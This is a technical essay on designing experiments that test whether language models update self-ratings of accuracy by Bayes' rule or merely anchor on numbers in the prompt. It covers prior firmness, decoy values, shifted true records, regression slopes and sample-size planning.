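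There is good reason to doubt that models give sample size its proper weight. Li and colleagues, whose coin experiments compared written-out tosses with stated counts, measured how many new tosses a model's existing estimate was worth. They varied the share of heads in the old evidence ($\pi$) and in $m$ new tosses ($\kappa$), and fitted

$$p_{\text{post}} = c + a\pi + S\kappa, \qquad w_{\text{obs}} = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

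where $p_{\text{post}}$ is the estimate after the new tosses and $c$ is a constant. The ratio of the two slopes, multiplied by the number of new tosses, gives the weight of the old evidence in tosses. For an ideal reasoner who has seen 64 tosses, it is 64.

Nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters gave 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 when the tosses were written out, and of 9 to 151 when the prompt only stated the counts. In the three smallest models, raising the stated number of tosses from 8 to 64 multiplied their weight by 0.7 to 3.5, when it should have multiplied it by 8. Such a model might take the 60% from "120 out of 200" and largely ignore the 200. Larger models responded to the stated number, but one overreacted and increased the weight 15-fold. The largest models were no closer to the correct weight than the smallest.

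Reasoning made a big difference. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either format. A self-rating experiment should therefore run with reasoning both on and off where possible, since a model that ignores sample size in a direct answer may handle it well after reasoning.

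### How firm was the first rating?

The warranted rating depends heavily on the assumed firmness of the first rating. After a first rating of 80% and 6 correct answers out of 10, the warranted rating is 66.7% if the first rating carries the weight of 5 trials and 78.2% if it carries the weight of 100. A revision to 70% would be too small in the first case and much too large in the second. Several methods can estimate firmness, but none is fully reliable.

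The simplest is to ask for the first rating many times in separate conversations and measure the spread. If the ratings have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the matching Beta distribution has a firmness of

$$n_0 = \frac{m(1 - m)}{s^2} - 1$$

If a model's repeated ratings average 80%, a standard deviation of 8.7 points implies a firmness of 20 trials, and one of 4 points implies 99. But the spread also depends on the temperature setting, and rounding can reduce it to zero. A model that gives 80% every time would have infinite firmness, and no record could justify changing its rating.

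Even without rounding, the spread of the answers may not match the uncertainty behind them. Someone who knows nothing about a coin may say 50% every time and still change their mind after a few tosses. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *BayesBench* when they compared models with an ideal reasoner. The probability a model gave to heads revealed only the average of its belief distribution, so they could not compare the rest of it.

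Answers from separate conversations may not express one consistent belief. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and checked whether someone could construct a set of bets against each model that would make it lose money whatever happened. When they asked in separate conversations, this was usually possible in more than half of the scenarios. Within one conversation, it was possible in 10% of them for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in one of 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Asking for self-ratings in one conversation doesn't fully solve the problem, because earlier answers can then anchor later ones.

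Another option is to ask the model for an interval. A model whose belief is Beta(16, 4) should give a 90% interval of about 64% to 92%. But models tend to give intervals that are much too narrow. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked small commercial models for order-of-magnitude estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The models' 99% intervals contained the right answer only about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly increased that share.

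If an interval is half as wide as it should be, the implied firmness is about four times too high. A rating worth 20 trials would seem to be worth 83, and the warranted rating after 6 successes in 10 trials would be 77.8% instead of 73.3%. A model that correctly revised to 73.3% would then seem to have overreacted. Epstein and colleagues corrected the intervals by measuring the errors on questions with known answers and widening later intervals to match. A researcher could do the same with self-ratings by first comparing a model's intervals with its measured success rates on many sets of questions.

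Token probabilities, where the developer makes them available, show how likely the model is to give each possible rating. In Epstein and colleagues' test of GPT-4o-mini, 90% intervals built from these probabilities contained the right answer 85% of the time, compared with 63% for the intervals the model stated. But the probabilities were sensitive to temperature and prompt length. Token probabilities can also be too extreme. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had to divide Gemma 3 12B's token scores by 3.3 before its confidence roughly matched its accuracy (*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*). *From Evidence to Belief* found that GPT-4o's token probabilities did not reflect differences in the credibility of a source.

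A more direct approach is to ask how many trials the rating is worth. *LLM-Prior* (2025) had a model turn verbal descriptions of a belief about a coin into Beta distributions. It produced Beta(5, 5), worth 10 tosses, for someone "quite confident" that the coin was fair, and Beta(18, 2), worth 20, for someone "very certain" that it usually landed heads. These are sensible translations of another person's words, but Li and colleagues list as an open question whether a model can predict how readily it will revise its own estimates.

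All of these methods estimate how firmly the model holds its rating, which may differ from how firmly it should. MIT Jameel Clinic's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* points out, in discussing repeated sampling, that even a very good model might be confidently wrong. A model that barely responds to 120 out of 200 because it is sure of its 80% for no good reason may be consistent with its confidence and still be unreasonable.

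Given these problems, it makes sense to calculate the warranted rating for a range of firmness values. If the plausible range is 5 to 100 trials, a record of 6 out of 10 warrants a rating between 66.7% and 78.2%, so a move to 60% is too large for any firmness value in that range.

### Why a population average deserves less weight

A population average is stronger evidence about one model when models differ less from each other. Suppose the average success rate across many models is 60%, and individual models differ from it with a standard deviation of 15 points. If nothing else distinguishes this model from the rest, the average should count as much as 0.24/0.0225 − 1, or about 10, trials of the model's own record. It therefore warrants a rating of roughly 73%, the same as if the model had answered 6 of 10 further trials correctly. Testing another thousand models would make the average more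 precise without making this model more similar to the others. If the standard deviation were only 5 points, the average would count as much as about 95 trials and warrant a rating of about 63%. A prompt that gives the average without the spread therefore doesn't contain enough information to determine how far the rating should move.

This calculation can still overstate how far the rating should move, because the first rating may already reflect the average. If the model started from the roughly 60% that similar models score and adjusted upward because these questions looked easy, being told the 60% figure again is no reason to change the rating. The record of one other model should normally get less weight than the average, because two models typically differ from each other by more than one model differs from the average.

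Doubts about the source also reduce the weight. If the record is genuine with probability $r$ and meaningless otherwise, the warranted weight is $r$ times the usual one. With $r$ = 0.5, a record of 120 out of 200 has a weight of 0.45 and warrants a rating of 70.9%. The value of $r$ should depend on what the record shows, since a very surprising result is more likely to be a mistake.

Models respond to sources, though not always sensibly. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products. Most preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals. But repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference, even though repetition adds no new evidence. Mentioning the 60% three times in a self-rating experiment might therefore have more effect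 than mentioning it once. Li and colleagues tested whether models gave less weight to a stated rate when its source was less reliable, and whether they abandoned it once coin tosses contradicted it. Of the six smaller models, only Qwen3-32B did both.

### What models do after advice and news

Kumaran and colleagues compared a model's changes in confidence with the changes Bayes' rule would require. They asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city and computed the model's confidence in its choice from the token probabilities. A second prompt then gave advice attributed to another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers made up this adviser, so they could have it agree, disagree or give no answer. They could also show the model its first answer or hide it.

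Suppose a model is 75% confident in its answer, and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.30}{0.75 \times 0.30 + 0.25 \times 0.70} = 56\%$$

When Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer, disagreeing advice changed its confidence by 2.58 times the warranted amount on average. In this example, a change of that size would leave its confidence at about 27%. Agreeing advice changed its confidence by only 1.1 times the warranted amount.

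The model gave more weight to more accurate advisers, but it also reacted to advice with no value. An adviser that is right 50% of the time on a two-way choice is no better than a coin flip, and the prompt included a note that 50% was random chance. Yet when such an adviser disagreed, the model switched its answer more often than not if its initial confidence was below about 77%. A model can therefore pass a test of whether it gives more weight to more reliable advice and still move much too far at every level of reliability.

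Reference values in self-rating experiments usually disagree with the first rating, so they may produce the same overreaction. A useful comparison is a record that confirms the first rating, such as 160 correct answers out of 200 for a model that first rated itself at 80%. The rating should stay at 80%, but later evidence should change it much less than it would have without the record.

Gemma also changed its mind more often when its first answer was hidden (32.5% of trials) than when it was visible (13.1%). Without any advice, seeing the answer made the model overconfident by 21 percentage points, whereas its confidence was almost exactly right when the answer was hidden. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a similar effect in six open-weight models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.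 A model may therefore hold its first rating more firmly when that rating stays in the conversation than when the same rating appears in a new conversation, so researchers should estimate this firmness under the conditions in which the model will revise the rating.

In another experiment, models mostly revised their forecasts too little, and often in the wrong direction. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026) introduced EvolveCast, a benchmark of 1,613 pairs of forecasting questions and news items. The researchers asked small open models for a forecast before and after each news item, and compared the change with the change in the average human forecast on the website Metaculus. The models did better when asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. One model with 8 billion parameters then agreed with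 the human forecasters almost 49% of the time, compared with 34% when the researchers inferred the direction from its two forecasts.

Some of this caution may come from the method. Models gave their forecasts on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to show a small revision, and human forecasters may have reacted to information beyond the news item in the prompt. But the contrast with Kumaran and colleagues' results is plausible, because an adviser's verdict applies directly to the model's answer, while a model has to work out what a headline implies for a forecast. A reference value is more like the adviser's verdict, since it is already on the same scale as the rating.

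The format can't be the whole explanation, though. When Yuan and colleagues put the human forecast itself in the prompt, the models' forecasts did not measurably improve. So we can't assume models will overreact to every number in a prompt.

### Tests of Bayesian consistency

Several research groups have tested more generally whether models revise probabilities as Bayes' rule requires. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models broadly did so after seeing coin tosses, and that most errors came from poor starting assumptions rather than poor updating. Samanta and colleagues got less favorable results from seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models usually moved their estimates in the right direction, but smaller models often moved them too little and larger ones often moved them too far toward 0 or 1.

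The direction and size of an update need separate tests. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measured the correlation between the updates models made and the updates Bayes' rule predicted, and found it was higher in larger and more capable models. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used a similar measure and found that consistency declined over long interactions. But a model that always moves half as far as it should would have a perfect correlation, so this measure can't show whether a model's updates are the right size.

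Filbry and colleagues measured the size of models' updates, and their results suggest that reasoning models can do the necessary arithmetic. They invented classes of proteins, told models how likely each experimental result was for each class, and asked for updated probabilities. Without reasoning, the models' answers diverged substantially from Bayes' rule after a few experiments. With reasoning, recent open models were close to exact whenever the problem had a solution they could calculate directly. If such a model rates itself at 60% after seeing 6 out of 10, it probably isn't because it can't calculate the update. But the protein problems stated the starting probabilities, while in a self-rating experiment the model has to decide how firm its first rating was.

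*BASIL* (2025) handles unstated starting points by asking the model how probable a claim is, and how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. It then calculates from these answers what the model should conclude. For self-ratings, a researcher could ask the model how likely its success rate is to be above 70%, and how likely a result of 6 out of 10 would be if the rate were above 70% and if it were not.

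A different kind of test uses the martingale property, which means that the expected future belief equals the present belief. If a model rates itself at 80% but expects the next batch of results to lower its rating to 70% on average, it already has reason to give a lower rating. In symbols, with $b_0$ as the present belief and $b_1$ as the future one,

$$E[b_1 \mid b_0] = b_0$$

We can check this for Beta(16, 4) and a single new question. Under this distribution, a correct answer has probability 0.8 and would raise the model's rating to 17/21, or 81.0%. A wrong answer has probability 0.2 and would lower the rating to 16/21, or 76.2%. The probability-weighted average of the two ratings is exactly 80%.

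He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a test by checking whether a model's initial belief predicts the direction of its later change. They fitted

$$b_1 - b_0 = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b_0 + \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the part of the change that the initial belief doesn't explain. The slope $\beta_1$ should be zero. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, so the model becomes more entrenched as it reasons. In 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive. In these experiments, another language model read the reasoning and scored the beliefs, and the changes came from the model's own reasoning rather than from new data.

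The regression can mislead in a self-rating experiment because the researcher chooses the reference values. If the researcher shows every model 60%, the highest ratings will fall furthest and the slope will be negative, even if each model follows Bayes' rule. The property holds only on average, weighted by the model's own probabilities for the results. To test it, a researcher could ask the model in advance how likely each score out of 10 is and how it would rate itself after each one, then compare the weighted average of those ratings with its first rating.

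But a copier can pass this test too. If a model predicts that it will get 80% of the questions right, and then reports whatever percentage it gets, its average future rating is 80%. The copier's rating moves too much, though. With Beta(16, 4) and 10 new questions, it would typically move by about 15 points, while the evidence would typically warrant a move of about 5. The model's total uncertainty about its success rate was only 8.7 points, so no evidence could justify a typical move of 15.

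Economists test whether beliefs move as far as the evidence warrants by comparing how much they move with how much uncertainty the evidence removes. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied this test and the martingale regression to language models choosing laboratory experiments. It found no entrenchment. The first results seem to have replaced most of the models' prior beliefs, and their later revisions were closer to the Bayesian standard.

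## Building the comparison: true, shifted and decoy values

A researcher can tell apart many of the explanations for a revision by comparing prompts that differ in one respect at a time, but not from a single before-and-after pair of ratings. Suppose again that a model rates its accuracy at 80% and gives that rating about as much weight as it would give results from 20 questions. The table lists eight things a researcher could show the model before it rates itself again, with the warranted rating for each and the rating we would expect from a model that copies whatever number it is shown.

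| Condition | What the model sees | Warranted rating | Copied rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data | The same question again | 80% | 80% |
| Own record | 12 of 20 correct (60%) | 70% | 60% |
| Shifted down | 8 of 20 correct (40%) | 60% | 40% |
| Shifted up | 16 of 20 correct (80%) | 80% | 80% |
| Larger sample | 120 of 200 correct (60%) | 61.8% | 60% |
| Borrowed record | Another model's 12 of 20 (60%) | about 77% | 60% |
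| Decoy value | "This is item 60 of the survey" | 80% | 60% |
| Raw outcomes | 20 results in a list, 12 of them correct | 70% | 80% |

The evidence comes from how the ratings change between rows. No single row is enough, since the two ratings are less than two points apart in the larger-sample row and identical in the shifted-up row.

### Asking again without data

Some runs should repeat the question without supplying a reference value. Any change in the answer in those runs comes from chance, reconsideration, or being asked again, and the same change is presumably part of the result in every other condition.

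The no-data prompt should otherwise match the prompts with data. In experiments on advice, Kumaran and colleagues kept the second prompt almost unchanged and put "xx" where the adviser's answer would have been. When "xx" also replaced the model's own first answer, any change in its answer could only come from random sampling or small differences in wording. When the first answer was visible and no advice was given, the model never changed its answer. A researcher who hides the first rating in the runs with data but shows it in the runs without data would therefore mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the data.

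The length of the conversation matters too. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight small open models rate how happy, interested, focused and impulsive they were, from 0 to 9, after each turn of a ten-turn conversation. They left each rating out of the rest of the conversation so that it could not act as an anchor. The models were given no data about these traits, but their ratings still changed significantly between the first and last turn in 26 of 32 combinations of model and trait, and rose by 0.30 to 0.86 points on average. If the runs with data contain a two-page test report, the runs without data should therefore contain two pages of other text.

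Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, tested whether models change their confidence when they build on their own answers. In one condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 answered a question and then four follow-ups, such as a request to elaborate. In the baseline condition, they answered the original question five times in separate conversations. Claude's confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points over the conversation and by 0.4 points over the separate repeats, so about 2.8 points of the drop seem to come from the conversation. The other two models' confidence hardly changed.

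The result for Claude rests on only 15 questions, and almost all of the drop came from the five open-ended ones, where confidence fell by 9.4 points. One of the follow-ups also asked what the model was most and least confident about, which could itself prompt doubt.

The baseline also has a problem, because its first repeat was probably collected or scored differently from the rest. Harshavardhan measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Gemini's error was about 0.33 at both the start and the end of the conversation, but in the baseline, where each repeat was a new conversation, it fell from 0.327 on the first repeat to 0.005 on the second and stayed there. The error also dropped sharply after the first repeat in the other two models. Harshavardhan concludes that Gemini's calibration naturally improves when it sees a question again,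 and that the ongoing conversation prevents this improvement. But a model in a new conversation has no memory of the previous one, so it can't improve from one repeat to the next.

Self-rating experiments can use the same check. Ratings from separate conversations should show no trend, whatever order the researcher puts them in. If a trend appears, the measurement has a fault that could also produce a false difference between conditions.

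The no-data condition is also useful for measuring compliance. Haaland and colleagues describe "demand treatments", in which the researcher tells participants what answer they expect. People respond only moderately to such statements. Some no-data runs could include the sentence "We expect most models to lower their rating." If the rating drops by 3 points after this statement and by 10 points after the model sees its own record, compliance is unlikely to explain the whole revision.

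### The model's own record, true and shifted

Showing the model its own true record measures how far its rating moves in the case that matters in practice. But if the record is 60%, a move from 80% to 70% could come from a model that follows Bayes' rule or from one that always moves halfway to any number it is shown.

The wording used to present the record may also have an effect. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), models moved their probabilities roughly 5 to 25% less, and more often in the wrong direction, when a statement appeared as someone's report than when it appeared as a plain fact. This may be because "someone said so" often implies doubt in ordinary conversation. "Your measured accuracy was 60%" and "An evaluator reported that your accuracy was 60%" are therefore different treatments, so the wording should stay the same across conditions unless the researcher is testing it.

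Shifted values isolate the effect of the number. Some runs get a record of 8 of 20 and others get 16 of 20, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the average revised ratings are 60% and 80%, a 40-point difference in the record produced a 20-point difference in the rating, so the update weight is 0.5.

Economists call this an active control group, because every participant receives information and only its content varies. As side effects, information draws attention to the topic, may reduce uncertainty, and in people can also cause an emotional response. These effects should be similar for 40% and 80%, so they largely cancel when a researcher compares the two. They don't cancel when the comparison is between a group that received a record and one that received nothing. But the experiment still needs the no-data runs, because any record may lower the rating, just as a prior score of any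 size lowered the grades models gave to texts.

Shifting the value does not by itself show whether the number worked as evidence or as an anchor, since the rating would follow it in both cases. Haaland and colleagues warn that people may not believe information that is too far from what they already think. Testing several values instead of two makes use of this, because a model that weighs credibility should respond proportionally less to a very surprising record, while a model that copies should follow it all the way.

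Some values should be above the model's first rating and some below it. In Owusu and Feldman's experiments, high numbers pulled small models more than low numbers did. Also, if every record is worse than the model expected, we can't tell a general tendency to lower ratings from a response to the data. To get true values above the first rating, we need some question sets on which the model underrates itself.

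### Changing the sample size or the source

An experimenter can test whether the rating responds to the amount of data as well as to the rate by showing 120 of 200 instead of 12 of 20. The larger sample lowers the warranted rating from 70% to about 62%.

The counts in this comparison, 120 and 200, are also numbers and might pull the rating upward, which would hide part of the warranted drop. To avoid this, some runs can describe the sample size in words, such as "a short quiz" and "several months of testing", with the same 60% in both.

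A borrowed record tests whether the model's rating depends on whose record it sees. The prompt gives the same 12 of 20 but truthfully attributes it to another model. If the rating falls as far as it did after the model's own record, the model is probably responding to the number regardless of its source.

But the rating shouldn't stay at 80% either, because models behave alike, so another model's result is some evidence about this one. The strength of that evidence depends on how similar the two models are. If the success rates of two randomly chosen models differ with a standard deviation of 21 points, the other model's record counts as much as about 3 of the model's own trials and justifies a rating of about 77%. If the two models are closely related and the standard deviation is only 5 points, the record counts as much as about 16 trials and justifies about 71%, which is hard to distinguish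 from the 70% that the model's own record would justify. The comparison is therefore clearer with a distantly related model.

A model may also know less about itself than its first rating suggests. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' self-descriptions fit other models about as well as the models that gave them, even though the descriptions were very consistent, with reliabilities between 0.8 and 0.95. A model can therefore repeat a rating of 80% many times without knowing anything specific about its own accuracy. Its first rating may then be an estimate for models in general, in which case a borrowed record deserves more weight than the consistency of the model's ratings would suggest.

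### Decoy values

Decoy values measure how much a number shifts an answer even when the number is irrelevant. In *Inflation Expectations, Learning, and Supermarket Prices*, Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia (2017) ran survey experiments on how households form inflation expectations, and Haaland and colleagues cite them among the economists who tested whether irrelevant numbers also change people's stated beliefs. Cavallo and colleagues also found that people in low-inflation settings had weaker prior beliefs about inflation. Such people should respond more to a new figure even if they aren't anchoring, so without a decoy, the size of their response can't show whether they revised their beliefs or anchored on the number.

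The decoy should resemble the reference value. If the real record appears as a percentage directly above the rating question, a survey item number in a header is a weak test. A closer match would be "This batch contains 60% of the survey", in the same position and with the same digits as the real record. The closest match is the identical number under both descriptions, as in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. That study also asked whether the true answer was higher or lower than the random number. Without such a question, the model might ignore the decoy.

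A model that ignores a decoy, such as an item number, may still be copying numbers. It could recognize that "12 of 20" is the relevant figure and copy it as 60% without weighing it against anything. If the decoy does have an effect, the model isn't necessarily irrational. It may assume that a number would not be in the prompt unless it mattered, or it may have almost no idea of its accuracy and use the only number available, as gpt-oss-120B appeared to do with invented quantities. It therefore helps to tell the model explicitly that the number is irrelevant, at least in some runs.

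A decoy can change a belief as well as the reported number. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott (2025) use this effect deliberately in *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)*. They ask people whether a quantity, such as the average household's yearly donation to charity, is higher or lower than a randomly assigned number, the anchor. They then ask for an estimate and measure a related decision, such as willingness to donate. In their eight experiments, the anchor mainly affected beliefs about that quantity, and the effect lasted several days.

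Economists' standard safeguards include a follow-up survey weeks later, which Haaland and colleagues recommend on the grounds that anchoring fades quickly and learning lasts. This safeguard is weaker if anchors can last for days, because a revision that persists for days may still be anchoring. It also has no direct equivalent for language models, since a model in a new conversation normally has access to neither the evidence nor the anchor.

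### Evidence without a number to copy

We can also show the model 20 questions with its answers, each marked right or wrong, instead of the total "12 of 20". This gives it the same evidence but no rate to copy. If its rating falls to about 70%, it must have got the information from the list.

Gupta and colleagues showed with coin tosses that models can learn from such lists. Larger models were not better at this, and in one family the largest model was generally worse at using the tosses than the smaller ones.

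A model may respond less to the list than to the figure because it miscounted or gave too much weight to the last few results, so a weaker response doesn't prove that it copied the figure. The researcher can check the count by asking for it in separate runs, and can shuffle the order of the results. If a model reasons before answering, it may count 12 of 20, write down "60%", and then copy its own figure, giving a rating of 60% instead of 70%. The list therefore prevents copying from the prompt but doesn't stop the model from neglecting its prior knowledge.

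Feedback can also use words instead of a count, as in "You answered somewhat more than half of the questions correctly." This is vaguer, so it warrants a smaller and less exact revision, but it contains no number that could act as an anchor.

Haaland and colleagues also recommend collecting some beliefs on a different scale from the information, and some in words, because numerical anchoring can't affect verbal answers. A model that has seen "12 of 20" could say whether it expects to get "almost all", "most" or "about half" of the next questions right. *Information Experiments* (Haaland, König and colleagues, 2024) also recommends asking about future outcomes, because a participant can't answer by mechanically adjusting an earlier answer.

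### When the evidence and the number point in opposite directions

In the conditions so far, learning and copying usually move the rating in the same direction, so we have to tell them apart by how far it moves. A percentile can make them move the rating in opposite directions.

Suppose a model expects to score 70 on a test and puts itself at the 60th percentile of comparable models. It then learns that those models average 75, with a standard deviation of 10. A score of 70 is half a standard deviation below that average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the share of models that score lower is

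$$\Phi\left(\frac{70 - 75}{10}\right) = \Phi(-0.5) \approx 0.31$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A real update therefore lowers the model's percentile from 60 to about 31, while copying raises it toward 75.

This reasoning assumes that the model still expects to score 70. But the high average may mean that the test is easier than the model thought. The model's first answer, which put a score of 70 at the 60th percentile, implies that it expected an average of about 67.5 (assuming the same spread), 7.5 points below the average it was then given. If it raises its own expected score by 7.5 points, to 77.5, its percentile should stay at 60. If it raises its expected score by half as much, its percentile should fall to 45. Any answer from 31 to 60 can therefore be reasonable, and the researcher should ask for the expected score again to see which percentile fits. It is simpler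 to have the model take the test first and tell it that it scored 70, so that only 31 fits.

An intermediate answer could also be a mixture. A model that works out 31 and is then pulled 40% of the way toward 75 would answer 49. Changing the average helps detect this. If comparable models average 65, a score of 70 is at the 69th percentile. Raising the average from 65 to 75 should lower the model's answer by 38 points, whereas copying would raise it by 10. The 40% mixture would lower it by only about 19. Changing the spread also helps. Increasing the standard deviation to 20, with the average still at 75, raises the warranted percentile from 31 to 40 without changing the number available for copying.

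The model might also fail because it can't calculate percentiles or confuses them with percentage scores. A control question about where another model with a score of 70 would rank can rule this out. If the model answers 31 for the other model and 65 for itself, the arithmetic isn't the problem.

Giving a model its error rate also makes belief revision and copying move its rating in opposite directions, with less arithmetic. If a model rates its accuracy at 60% and is told that it got 30% of the questions wrong, belief revision raises the rating toward 70%, while copying lowers it toward 30%.

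### Shifting values without false statements

The obvious way to shift a record is to make one up, but many researchers would rather not deceive a model. A made-up record can also fail, because the model may notice that the result doesn't match its answers if the questions are still in the conversation.

Economists generally consider it unacceptable to deceive people, so they have looked for alternatives. One is to give different groups different true figures, such as two real expert forecasts that disagree. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues object that suitable true figures are hard to find and usually don't differ much. This is much less of a problem with language models, because a researcher can have a model answer thousands of questions and draw different samples from its real results.

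Suppose a model has answered 2,000 questions and got 60% right. The success rate in random samples of 20 questions will have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. Roughly one sample in nine will contain at most 8 correct answers or at least 16, so the 40% and 80% records in the table can occur by chance. The experimenter can truthfully tell the model that these are its results on 20 questions drawn at random from a longer record.

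Larger samples deserve more weight but differ less from one another. For samples of $n$ questions, a true success rate $p$ and a first rating worth $n_0$ trials, the standard deviation of the warranted ratings is

$$\frac{n}{n + n_0}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}{n + n_0}$$

The warranted rating varies most when $n = n_0$, so the best sample size is about the number of trials the first rating is worth. In our example, the warranted rating varies by 5.5 points with samples of 20, but by only 3.1 with samples of 200.

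The sample must be drawn at random. If a researcher searches for a sample with 8 correct answers and presents it as an ordinary result, the record is accurate but misleading. The same is true of a record of only the hardest questions. A researcher can show such a record if the prompt explains how it was chosen, but the model should then give it less weight as evidence about ordinary questions.

Another honest method uses a message with a known chance of being wrong. In some economic experiments, participants learn that a message is true with probability $p$ and otherwise states the opposite of the truth. Researchers could tell a model, for instance, that a report on whether it scored above the average is correct three times out of four. Both messages are then legitimate, and Bayes' rule gives the exact update that each one warrants. Haaland and colleagues note that this set-up is more artificial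 and gives people more room to believe what they like.

### Estimating the two slopes

To estimate how far people move toward the information they receive, economists regress the change in each person's belief on the gap between the information and the first belief. We can extend the regression in Haaland and colleagues' review to include decoys:

$$r_1 - r_0 = \beta_0 + \beta_1 (R \times g) + \beta_2 (D \times g) + \beta_3 R + \beta_4 D + \beta_5\, g + \epsilon$$

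Here $r_0$ is the first rating and $r_1$ the revised one. Every run has a randomly assigned number $x$, and $g = x - r_0$ is the gap between that number and the first rating. $R$ is 1 if the prompt presents the number as the model's own record, and $D$ is 1 if it presents the number as a decoy. In the no-data runs, $R$ and $D$ are both 0 and the model doesn't see the number.

- $\beta_1$ is the slope on relevant numbers. For a record of 20 questions in our example, the warranted value is 0.5.
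- $\beta_2$ is the slope on decoys, and the warranted value is 0.
- $\beta_3$ and $\beta_4$ measure any change caused by the presence of a record or a decoy, whatever its value.
- $\beta_5$ measures movement toward the assigned number in runs where the model never saw it.

Leaving out $\beta_5$ can produce an apparent update where there was none. Suppose a model's ratings vary at random around 80%, and the assigned number is 60 but the model never sees it. After a first rating of 85%, the second rating will be 5 points lower on average. After a first rating of 75%, it will be 5 points higher. The gap, meaning the assigned number minus the first rating, is −25 points in the first case and −15 in the second. The change and the gap therefore both rise by 10 points, which gives a slope of 1, as we would expect from perfect copying. People show a weaker form of this effect, for example when they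 mistype the first rating or think harder about the second.

Using the average of many first ratings from separate conversations as $r_0$ removes most of the problem. With 25 ratings, the average has a fifth of the random error of a single rating.

The difference $\beta_1 - \beta_2$ shows how much more the model responds to a relevant number than to an irrelevant one. It measures the amount of learning only if an irrelevant number affects the model's answer as much as a relevant one would if the model ignored its meaning. This condition can fail because a model might pay more attention to anything that looks like a test result and therefore copy it more. A model that copies every test result and ignores every decoy would have $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0$, the largest possible difference without overshooting, even though it never weighs any evidence.

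For this reason, the regression should estimate $\beta_1$ separately for small and large records. In our example, the warranted slopes are 0.5 for 20 questions and 0.91 for 200, while copying would give a slope of 1 for both.

The weights economists find in people vary a lot. Haaland and colleagues report 0.39 for inflation expectations after a professional forecast, 0.32 for the risk of a recession, and 0.18 for house prices. None of these is a target for language models, since the right weight differs from case to case.

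### Randomization, repeats and sample size

Every run should use a new conversation, and a program should randomly assign its condition and shuffle the order of the runs. Companies can change a model or the software around it without notice, so running all the decoys on Monday and all the true records on Friday could produce a difference unrelated to the numbers. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* shuffled its runs, but had to collect the data for one version of Gemini 3.8 Flash in two separate periods. Because the questions also differed between the two periods, the study did not interpret differences between them.

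Researchers also have to decide whether to collect the first rating in the same conversation or in separate ones. Kumaran and colleagues point out that with a language model, unlike with a person, a researcher can obtain a first answer and then continue as if it had never been given. If the first rating comes from separate conversations, the model sees the record without having answered 80% earlier in the same conversation. This prevents its own earlier answer from influencing the next one, but it is less like ordinary use, where the earlier answer remains visible. With enough runs, it's worth doing both.

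Thousands of runs on the same questions tell us a lot about those questions and little about the model in general. Suppose the effect of a number varies between question sets with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and ratings within a set vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. With $J$ question sets and $m$ runs per set in each of two conditions, the standard error of the average difference between the conditions is

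$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{J} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{Jm}}$$

If $\tau$ is 5 points and $\sigma$ is 9 points, 20 question sets with 50 runs each give a standard error of 1.2 points. Ten times as many runs on the same 20 sets would only reduce it to 1.1 points, but spreading the original 1,000 runs over 100 sets would reduce it to 0.6.

To detect a 5-point difference with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, we need about 13 sets with 10 runs each per condition. To detect a 2-point difference, we need about 81. Decoys of 40 and 80 would produce a 2-point difference if their anchoring index were 0.05, so we need many more sets to show that a decoy has almost no effect than to show that a true record has a large one.

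The analysis also has to treat runs on the same question set as related, because treating them as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* resampled whole groups of related questions 5,000 times and recalculated the result each time. Martorell and Bianchi used a regression with separate random terms for each conversation and each topic.

It helps to decide in advance what effect size would be too small to matter. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* set this limit at 0.10 for the anchoring index and published it before collecting the main data. Of its 45 planned tests across several biases, 11 confirmed an effect in some direction, but only one effect was clearly larger than its limit. The study stresses that a nonsignificant result doesn't show that there is no effect.

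A model that starts at 95% can rise by only 5 points but can fall by 95, so upward shifts will seem to have less influence. Using questions with first ratings near the middle of the scale avoids most of this problem. Otherwise, the researcher can analyze log-odds instead of percentages. In log-odds, a shift from 80% down to 60% is as large as a shift from 80% up to about 91%.

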